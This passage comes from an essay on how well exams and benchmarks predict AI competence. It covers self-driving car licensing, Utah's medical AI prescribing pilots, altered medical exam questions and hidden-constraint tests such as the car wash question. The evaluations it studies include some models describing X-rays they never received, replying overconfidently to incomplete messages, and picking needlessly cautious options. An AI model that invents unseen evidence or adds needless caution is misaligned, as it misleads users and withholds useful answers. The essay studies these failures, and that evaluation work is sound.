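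These checks appear in the rules, so an evaluator can look up what supports a human licence. Some companies had suggested that a self-driving car should be ready for the road once it could pass a driving test. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020), Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, replied that a human candidate has to pass written, vision and road tests but also has to show a birth certificate, a requirement people hardly notice. The certificate proves that the candidate is a human being and is at least 16 (or the local minimum age). A 12-year-old can't get a licence, even one who drives perfectly and knows every rule.

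According to Koopman, being 16 is a proxy for several abilities that the driving test never measures. A 16-year-old can usually cope with ambiguity and think through the consequences of an action. They notice when a situation has become unpredictable and take more care, and they mostly respond reasonably when something completely unexpected happens. They also understand that they are responsible for what they do.

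Age is only a rough measure of maturity, and 16-year-olds are often poor drivers. Many places also restrict new drivers or make them practise with an adult first. But the argument holds as long as the age limit screens for something the driving test misses, and the example of the 12-year-old suggests that it does. Supporters of self-driving cars can fairly reply that software never drives drunk or looks at a phone. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't help when a car meets a situation its software can't interpret.

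Engineers could test some of these abilities directly. To see whether a car drives more carefully when its software is uncertain, they can smear dirt on a camera, or put an object on the road that the software is unlikely to recognise, and measure whether the car slows down. They can also compare the software's confidence in its judgements with how often it was right. They could test how the car handles ambiguity by staging Koopman's example of a truck that has broken down on a two-lane road. The rules forbid crossing the double yellow line, but most drivers would go around the truck once the other lane was clear. The car fails if it waits several hours or pulls out into oncoming traffic.

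Emergencies may be easier to test on a machine than on a person. Koopman points out that ordinary driving tests do not include a burst tyre or a loss of brakes. A company can simulate both thousands of times, and if the simulation is realistic, the result applies to every car that runs the same software.

Responding to the unexpected is much harder to test, because any scenario a tester writes down is one that somebody expected. Testers can keep their scenarios secret from the developers, which would show how the car handles things its makers did not prepare it for. A good result on 500 secret scenarios would be useful, but it would cover only the kinds of event that testers think of. A tester who forgot to include silence when testing a speech recogniser would probably miss similarly obvious situations when testing a car.

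Responsibility probably can't be tested. A 16-year-old who drives recklessly risks injury, a fine or the loss of their licence, which presumably makes most of them more careful. None of this applies to driving software, so the law has to hold the company behind it responsible.

Koopman concludes that no driving test can be enough. He wants evidence that the company followed a sound engineering process, as aircraft makers must, with road tests to check that the process worked. He also wrote in 2020 that machine learning systems were notoriously bad at recognising unfamiliar situations. Systems have improved a great deal since then, but a driving test would not show whether they have become better at this.

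### Licensing AI in stages

Several proposals would give AI systems some of the checks that surround a human exam. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked whether it was time to license medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, and a language model that helps with diagnosis and treatment does not fit that framework well. A table in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes "digital boards" that would hear complaints and could put a system on probation, require changes to the model or revoke its licence. Developers would be liable for harm when a system performs low-risk tasks with high autonomy.

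Other proposals are modeled more closely on a doctor's career. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a plan for AI systems to pass the traditional certification exams, work under expert clinicians as residents do, and be recertified over time. The FDA has also proposed a "board exam" model, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), in which AI devices would be compared with average clinicians and monitored for changes in performance after launch.

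The exam is probably the weakest part of these plans. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, but few people concluded that it was fit to practise. Regulators who reuse questions from human exams would also inherit those exams' omissions, as the benchmarks that copied AIME did. Supervised practice is more likely to expose situations that exams skip, because the cases come from real patients and nobody has to think of them in advance.

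In October 2026 the company Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system can prescribe only topical treatments. Normally anyone who practises medicine in Utah needs a state licence, but one programme allows the state to relax its rules temporarily. An earlier pilot under the same programme, which began in January with the company Doctronic, lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions.

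Both pilots reduce supervision in steps. The Nolla figures come from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The Doctronic figures come from Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

| | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals) |
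|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients, two doctors each | First 250 patients |
| Doctors review each prescription afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 patients |
| Doctors review only a sample | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Random samples |

Nolla's patients can also message a licensed doctor through the app at any time. Before each new stage, the company needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, and no serious adverse events.

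The agreement target is fairly demanding. A system that doctors agree with 90% of the time in the long run would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 patients. But samples this small can easily miss rare failures. A serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not occurring among the first 100 patients, and a 61% chance among the first 500. In the last stage, a doctor would see only about one in ten such errors, unless the patient had a side effect or the case reached a doctor in some other way.

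Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is enough to detect an error that affects one patient in 1,000, if the cases include the situation that causes it. If heavy make-up causes the error and the test photographs all show clean skin, the tests will miss it no matter how many cases they include.

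Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of the earlier pilot, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* adds that agreement rose to 97% after a second doctor reviewed the cases. Presumably some of the original disagreements were mistakes by the first doctor, or cases where either decision was reasonable.

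In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That addresses the first stage of the pilot, but the members were mainly concerned about what would happen once the AI could act without a doctor's approval. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Eric Bressman, one of those who had asked whether to license medical AI, said Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". Sunil adds that Bressman and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

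Utah does place responsibility on the company. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output, or suggest in its advertising that the state endorses the product. Nolla must also have a plan for monitoring potential risks as well as identified ones, so the agreement addresses the part of Koopman's list that nobody can test.

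It is harder to ensure that a system can recognise an unusual case. Doctronic's system must pass a case to a doctor if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. For a third Utah pilot, which also renews prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania and pregnancy among the risks that trigger an immediate review. Such a list helps with the dangers it includes, but the system has to detect any other problem without it. When people apply for a driving licence, a birth certificate takes the place of testing for this and other abilities.

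The Doctronic results give only indirect evidence about this. Doctors judged 69% of the system's referrals appropriate, so it may often refer patients who don't need it, which wastes time but does little harm. Cases it should have referred but didn't are more worrying. In the first two stages, a doctor reviews every prescription and could catch these cases, but a doctor reading the AI's record may not see what it failed to ask.

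## Experiments with altered professional exam questions

Researchers can look for situations that evaluations miss by altering exam questions that a model answers well, in ways that should not trouble a qualified person. Much of this work uses MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. A human candidate needs about 60% to pass, and experts score 87%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on it in September 2026. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 94.7%, and even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed with 67.5%.

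These scores are good evidence of medical skill only if the models work out their answers instead of remembering them, do not depend on hints in the options, and would notice if a question had no right answer. Altered questions can test such assumptions one at a time, and the results support some of them. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) shuffled the options of 100 MedQA questions. For three of the four models tested, any effect on accuracy was within five percentage points.

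### Removing the right answer

Exam candidates can assume that one of the options is right, but a doctor might ask an assistant to choose between three drugs when none of them suits the patient. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice when the right answer is missing. It took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The check was important because medical exams often ask for the best option, and when that option is gone, the second best may still be reasonable.

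All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers out of 68 to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29 (81% to 43%). The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) each got 18 to 25 fewer questions right, though the paper's text and table don't match on which model lost how many. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 2.7 to 18.9 percentage points. The bounds of all the published intervals are multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68, so they may come from an earlier version of the question set.

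Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. But the altered question is also a different task. Someone who half remembers the right treatment can pick it out of a list, but to reject the whole list, they must know enough to rule out every option. No doctors took the altered test, and they might lose some marks on it too.

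In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) addressed part of this problem by separately examining questions that a model could reliably answer. They took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, deleted the correct option and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 20.7% of the time. The rates were only slightly lower, at 10.2% and 19.4%, on questions that the model had answered correctly in all three earlier runs, so lack of knowledge explains little of the failure.

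Some of the wrong choices come from the exam convention that every question has an answer. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty for wrong answers, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it could reliably answer. When the prompt also said that there might be no valid option, this fell to 9.1%. A human candidate who got no such warning might also pick the least bad option, so the 31.2% is weak evidence of a defect. The 9.1% is stronger evidence because the model had been warned.

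The scoring rule complicates matters a little. Models were told that a right answer earned four points, a wrong one lost one point and abstaining earned nothing. If a model gives an option a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from choosing that option is

$$4p - (1 - p) = 5p - 1,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.2. An unsure model could thus choose an option and still be following the rule sensibly. Doubling the penalty raises this threshold to one third, however, and the error rates hardly moved. The models were either fairly confident in their wrong choices or not weighing the odds at all.

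Models may also do better in mathematics than in other subjects. On 340 questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. The two sets differ in other ways, including the number of options, and ambiguous answers are more likely outside mathematics. But medicine is probably closer to the mixed set in this respect.

### Removing the options

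Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 12 of their models the same questions without the answer options, because real patients do not come with a list of four possible diagnoses. Across 2,576 questions from MedQA and two other medical benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and each model lost between roughly 24 and 40 points. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest both with and without the options.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the fall. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its multiple-choice score is $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 82.3% then means that $k$ is about 76%, so losing the chance to guess should lower the score by about six points instead of 31. A model may also know enough to eliminate two or three options without being able to name the right answer unprompted, which would make the loss larger.

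Another part of the fall probably comes from the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question in the three sets, including any that make little sense without a list of options. A question about the best next step can also have several defensible answers, while the grader, Claude Sonnet 5, checked for a match with the official one. An independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts, so the grading seems accurate, but even accurate grading will reject sensible answers that differ from the key. The expert score of 87% comes from the multiple-choice version, and without doctors' scores on the open version, we can't tell how much of the 31-point fall is specific to models.

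The same researchers tested memory by showing models only the answer options and asking them to write the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen many of those before, although distinctive options can also make a question guessable. On average, multiple-choice accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct. But most of every model's correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct, so memory seems to raise the scores somewhat without accounting for most of them.

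### Removing or contradicting the facts

The models that described X-rays they had never received failed to notice that something essential was missing. Afrasyab looked for the same failure in text, using 50 health conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. Software deleted the second half of the user's last message in each conversation. A good reply would ask for the missing information or at least make clear that the answer was uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to all 50.

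The measured rate of overconfidence depends on who grades the replies. In a sample of 50 replies, four AI judges rated 24% as too confident on average, while the majority verdict of three doctors was 46%. One of the doctors was Afrasyab, the paper's only author. The other two, who were independent of the study, rated 48% and 30% of the replies as too confident.

Automatic deletion is also a crude way to remove facts. Afrasyab checked the 33 different messages behind the sample and found that 14 were still answerable and that seven asked for something like rewriting a text, which doesn't call for medical caution. A majority of the doctors judged half of the 28 replies to clinical messages that did lack important information to be overconfident, so the bad deletions do not explain the result. In 24 of the 33 messages, the text stopped in the middle of a word, so most people would realise that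 the message was incomplete.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, added facts instead of removing them. They wrote 100 new questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, in which a familiar pattern suggests one answer but another detail rules it out. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which normally suggests a possible brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Another concerns a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. Of the 100 questions, 53 offered the option of seeking more information.

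In this experiment, five doctors also took the questions online, with a two-hour limit, and averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. A panel of doctors had judged the questions reasonable for a new medical graduate, but the practising doctors got about a third of them wrong. An altered question may therefore be hard for people even if its answer looks obvious to the person who wrote it.

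At least three of the five doctors missed each of 20 questions on the 100-question test. The doctors averaged 36% on those 20 and 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the 20, almost the same as its score on the whole test. The confidence interval is wide (32% to 70%), but there is no sign that the model found the same questions hard. If it did not, a keystone set (questions that only someone who understands the concept can answer) that works for doctors may fail for a model.

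Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to exploit a suspected weakness of language models, and they concede that doctors are unlikely to meet these cases, so we can't use their results to estimate how often a model would fail in a clinic. The models they tested also date from 2024 and very early 2025. In the 2026 experiments, better models still accepted invalid options and incomplete messages, but the questions were different, so we can't compare the results to measure how much models have improved. None of the 2026 experiments included the strongest models available at the end of that year.

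### Checking an exam against hospital records

Altered questions can show that a score depends on something it shouldn't, but not whether the original score predicts useful work. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that researchers should test this directly. Psychologists check a depression questionnaire by comparing its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses. Researchers have run similar checks on medical licensing exams, including a study of how scores relate to later professional success, but they studied people rather than language models. Yet Alaa and colleagues examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% of the studies relied on benchmarks made from medical exams.

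The researchers used hospital records to check whether MedQA measures usable medical knowledge. For each MedQA question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten doctors' notes from a large academic hospital in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the real cases. If MedQA measures usable knowledge, a model that answers a question correctly should usually get the matching cases right.

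| Model | MedQA | All hospital cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

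The first three columns of figures come from the paper. The last follows from them if they all cover the same questions. Let $a$ be a model's MedQA accuracy, $r$ its accuracy on all the hospital cases, and $\alpha$ its accuracy on cases matched to questions it got right. Its accuracy on the remaining cases is then

$$\beta = \frac{r - a\alpha}{1 - a},$$

although rounding in the published figures could shift the result by about four points.

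Alaa and colleagues compare $\alpha$ with $r$ and conclude that a correct MedQA answer does little to predict success on real cases. This comparison understates MedQA's predictive value, because $r$ already includes the cases matched to correct answers. Comparing $\alpha$ with $\beta$ is more favourable to MedQA. PMY MedLlama got 45% of the cases right when it had answered the matching question correctly and about 9% when it hadn't. For GPT-4, though, the two figures are nearly the same. Even the models for which MedQA was most predictive got roughly half of the real cases right when they had answered the matching question correctly.

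MedQA did much worse at ranking the models. Llama 3 came second to last on the exam and first on the hospital cases. The paper calls the correlation between the two sets of scores modest, but the published figures give a correlation of about −0.06. Without GPT-4, which often failed to answer when given real notes, it is 0.18. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but a hospital choosing among them by exam score would have picked PMY MedLlama and missed two clearly better models.

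The poor match has several possible causes. The hospital cases had no answer options, and the later experiment by Nananukul and Kejriwal shows how much difference that can make. Real notes are also longer and full of irrelevant detail, while exam questions give only what the candidate needs. MedQA focuses more on diagnosis and less on treatment than the hospital's notes do. A doctor's recorded decision may not have been the only good one, and matching a question to a case by its answer alone is a rough method, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. They present the experiment as a demonstration that such checks are feasible, and it is more convincing as that than as a final verdict on MedQA.

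Evidence from members of the public is consistent with the hospital results. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared people's scores on medical scenarios, which they tried to solve with a model's help, with the model's own scores on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. GPT-4o scored higher than its users in all 20 comparisons. Across the three models tested, there were several cases where the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios. Some of this gap probably comes from how people described the symptoms or what they did with the advice. The exam tests neither, because its questions already contain the relevant facts in medical language.

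A total score can also hide the most dangerous errors. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT-4 passed the Japanese medical licensing exam, but that language models sometimes chose options a doctor must never choose. They recommend adding other assessments, such as simulated consultations with actors, much as British medical graduates must pass a practical assessment as well as a written one.

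Alaa and colleagues would keep benchmarks but have hospitals validate them. Each hospital would check public benchmarks against its own records and publish only the validation scores, so patient data would stay in the hospital. A hospital could then learn whether an exam score is relevant to its own patients. The method would be less useful for finding situations that benchmarks omit, such as a missing scan or a patient who stops mid-sentence, because doctors' notes mostly describe consultations without such problems.

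## Experiments with everyday questions that leave something unsaid

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. That requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out an otherwise attractive answer. A model that fails an altered medical question may not know enough medicine, but a lack of specialist knowledge can't explain this failure.

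The question spread quickly, and the software company Opper asked 53 models to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose driving on the first try. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models chose driving every time (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), 15 did so sometimes, and 33 never did. The overall success rate stayed at about 20%, so the repetition mostly changed which models looked reliable.

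Some of the right answers were given for reasons that had little to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the first try because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, got ten out of ten, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro got four. Wunderlich takes a perfect score to mean that the model's reasoning reliably overrides the short distance, but a model that tends to recommend driving for any errand would also get ten out of ten.

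### What 10,000 people answered

Many people objected that humans would fail the question too. Opper therefore had Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, give 10,000 people the same two-way choice. Of them, 71.5% chose driving, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. With so many participants, chance could shift this figure by only about one percentage point.

Perhaps more than a quarter of people simply got the question wrong. They chose between two buttons, with nothing at stake and no reason to think for long. But carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation. If everyone who paid attention chose driving, 57% of the participants would have to have pressed a button at random to produce that many wrong answers. The short distance may well mislead people as it misleads models.

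The other possibility is that the question is ambiguous because it leaves out the car's location. Someone who pictures the car already at the car wash can sensibly walk there. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have read it this way in one run, when it suggested walking over and then driving the car through the wash. The human participants only pressed a button, so nobody knows how many of them pictured the same thing. Specifying that the car is parked at home would help separate the two explanations, because ambiguity about the location could no longer account for the wrong answers.

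On either reading, the question is less obvious than it looked. By exam designers' standard formula, an item that 71.5% of people get right carries about 0.20 units of information, four fifths of the maximum, so it wouldn't be too easy for a human exam. A designer who skipped it because "everyone knows that" would have been wrong about people as well as machines. The test still shows a large difference, since most people chose driving and 33 models never did, but it doesn't show that models fail a question every person gets right.

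### BrainBench

One question can't show how common such failures are. For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions in 20 categories and gave them to eight models from the Claude and GPT families. One category covers hidden physical constraints, with questions such as whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to have your boat repaired. Others involve broken devices, false premises or a view that the observer couldn't have.

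The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right, and the worst two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, got 39.7%. Hidden physical constraints tied for the hardest category, with an average of 40%, while questions about exponential growth averaged 95%. Extended thinking added about three points overall but lowered scores in some categories, including a drop of 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on simple physics. Each category has only five questions, however. Tang describes ten runs per question but reports 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs, and the published scores fit three. If so, GPT-5.4's drop amounts to four answers out of 15.

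Tang intended every question to take an adult a few seconds, but collected no formal human baseline. The car wash result makes this a serious gap. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call the provider. The official answer is to call, yet plenty of people would search on their phone's mobile connection. All eight models failed three of the questions in every run. Tang regards these as blind spots the models share, but a debatable official answer would produce the same result.

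### Varying the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to find out whether a model's answer depends on the hidden constraint at all. They began with seven models whose weights are public, which let them calculate the exact probability of each answer. For a distance $d$, they defined the score

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in the car wash question, and did the same in a question about going out for coffee, where the distance really should decide the answer.

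If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car wash score would be negative at every distance. If the need for the car were just one consideration among others, the two scores would follow

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a roughly constant negative number. All seven models were closer to the second pattern. Take Qwen3-32B at 10 metres. Its score was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, so the errand did push it towards driving, but it was still about 130 times more likely to answer "walk" than "drive". It did not favour driving to the car wash until the distance reached two kilometres.

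GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that favoured driving at 100 metres. It barely favoured walking even for a coffee 10 metres away (0.9), so a small shift was enough to reverse its preference. In Opper's test, which used a different format, it chose driving once in ten tries.

Six of the seven car wash curves start well on the "walk" side. This is stronger evidence than the similarity in shape between the coffee and car wash curves, which Li and colleagues emphasise (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97). Any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly, even if one stays on the "drive" side throughout. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the curves show their immediate inclination, not what they would answer after thinking.

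### Which constraints models miss

The same researchers built a larger test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), with 500 prompts. Of these, 142 are basic scenarios in which a hidden constraint applies. The rest are mostly variants, including 141 rewrites that remove the constraint. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and another model graded the answers.

| Hidden constraint | Example | Average accuracy when it applies |
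|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure: a step or time window is missed | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the business doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the method can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition fails | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

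The models averaged 84.2% over all 142 scenarios, so they handle most hidden constraints. Presence constraints were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models, and Llama 4 Scout got only 29.4% of those answers right. GPT-OSS-120B, which did best when Li and colleagues varied the distance, had the lowest overall score.

Average accuracy was lower, at 73.9%, on the rewrites without a constraint. A model might do worse there because it tends to choose the cautious option, but HOB can't establish this. The rewrites are on average about ten words longer or shorter than the originals, and human graders agreed with the automatic grader less often on them.

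### Paired questions

To test for such a habit, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which one small edit removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. Five human raters judged each version, and a pair stayed in the set only if at least four of them agreed on the best action for both versions. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed this and some other checks. The label of HOB's car wash scenario appears among 15 candidates that failed even after a rewrite. The cause might be clumsy wording or the version without the constraint, but the failure fits the suspicion that the famous question is less clear than it seems.

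Let $p_A$ be how often a model picks the cautious option (the one the constraint calls for) when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ how often it picks that option when the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference,

$$S = p_A - p_R,$$

and balanced accuracy puts it on a scale where guessing scores one half:

$$\frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2}.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 picked the cautious option every time the constraint applied, so $p_A = 1.00$. It also picked that option about 18% of the time when the constraint did not apply, so its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is 0.91. A model that always picked the cautious option would also have $p_A = 1.00$, but its selectivity would be zero and its balanced accuracy 0.50.

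| | Cautious option when the constraint applies | Cautious option when it doesn't | Balanced accuracy | Presence constraints applied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.938 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.913 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.908 | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.819 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.805 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.705 | 28% |
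| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.933 | not given |

A tester who sets out to cover a skipped situation can leave out another. If a test about a car wash 50 metres away asks only about washing the car, a model that always recommends driving gets full marks. The test leaves out the equally obvious case of someone who wants to buy a gift card there and can walk. Tests with missing X-rays have the same problem, because a model that asked for the image even when it already had it would pass all of them.

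All ten models in the experiment scored higher on cases where the constraint applied than on balanced accuracy. The rankings also differed. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first on those cases to fourth on balanced accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second.

The human figures are probably slightly too high, because the same ratings decided which pairs stayed in the set. Balanced accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, which may not suit every use. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas walking to a car wash without the car wastes the whole trip. On the published figures, Claude Opus 4.6 does better than DeepSeek V4 Pro once a missed constraint is treated as nearly ten times as bad as an unnecessary precaution. That comparison is rough because it depends on about five wrong answers by DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it shows why a tester should report both error rates as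 well as the combined score.

Graders can have the same bias. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade 480 answers whose correctness they knew. When the grading instructions described the constraint, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers in cases where the constraint no longer applied. When the instructions contained only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

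### Why models miss the constraint

One explanation is that a conspicuous detail, such as a short distance, outweighs the unstated requirement. HOB includes 19 scenarios that each come in three versions, with a strong, medium or weak cue. In one, the car wash is 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. In the earlier experiment, hiding the distance also moved all seven models towards driving, while hiding the purpose of the trip had smaller and less consistent effects.

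In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this salience bias. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests for help with impossible tasks, surrounded by numbers that invite a calculation. Someone might want to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it points out that the task is impossible and doesn't give a plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models tested, at 54.8%, and eight models scored below 30%. The researchers acknowledge that these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because they rewrote questions that were too easy for a strong model and kept ones that it failed.

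Models failed more often on items with more numbers. This supports the explanation, but each scenario kept its numbers throughout the rewriting, so the comparison is between different scenarios. Those with many numbers may also have been harder for other reasons.

Wu and colleagues go further and argue that models have the relevant knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. They took cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the impossibility again without the misleading task. More than 90% of the new answers were right. But the models had already shown that they knew about the problem in these cases by mentioning it. By my estimate from the published rates, such cases make up only about 20% to 60% of each model's failures, and the experiment doesn't test whether the models had the knowledge in the rest.

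Missing context may also explain some of the failures. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. With no further instructions, the model never recommended driving. When the prompt described the user's car and said it was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 30% of the runs. Supplying the car's location therefore helped, but the model still failed in most runs.

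In CORE-100, a more direct hint worked better. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97%, while a clause about the couch's fabric made almost no difference. The weight clause gives the model the conclusion it needs, whereas a model told that the car is in the driveway must still infer why that matters.

In Jo's experiment, asking the model to state the goal helped more than giving it the facts. When Jo told it to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. The task it wrote down was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those runs, and about getting the person there in the three failures.

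This fix usually failed inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the same instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Used alone, the instructions produced the right answer in all 20 runs and in all 100 runs of a follow-up. Inside the 60-line prompt of an interview coaching product, they produced it in 0% or 30% of runs, depending on the user profile. In one case the model began with "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly explained why the car had to be there.

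Jo blames instructions in the product's prompt that encourage the model to answer first and reason later. This is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate and set rules about style and length, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of these instructions. It also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so we can't tell how much the goal-stating format contributed to the newer model's results.

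None of these prompting experiments checked whether the model would still recommend walking to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues did check, giving four models three general prompts: to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, and to break down the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 unnecessarily cautious 4.9 points more often. It raised the model's accuracy by just 0.4 points in cases where the constraint applied, although the model had been missing about 8% of them.

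A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most important resource in the question was unavailable. This raised DeepSeek R1's rate of unnecessary caution by 31 percentage points but barely changed its accuracy on constrained questions. A tester who used only constrained questions would have concluded that the prompt was harmless.

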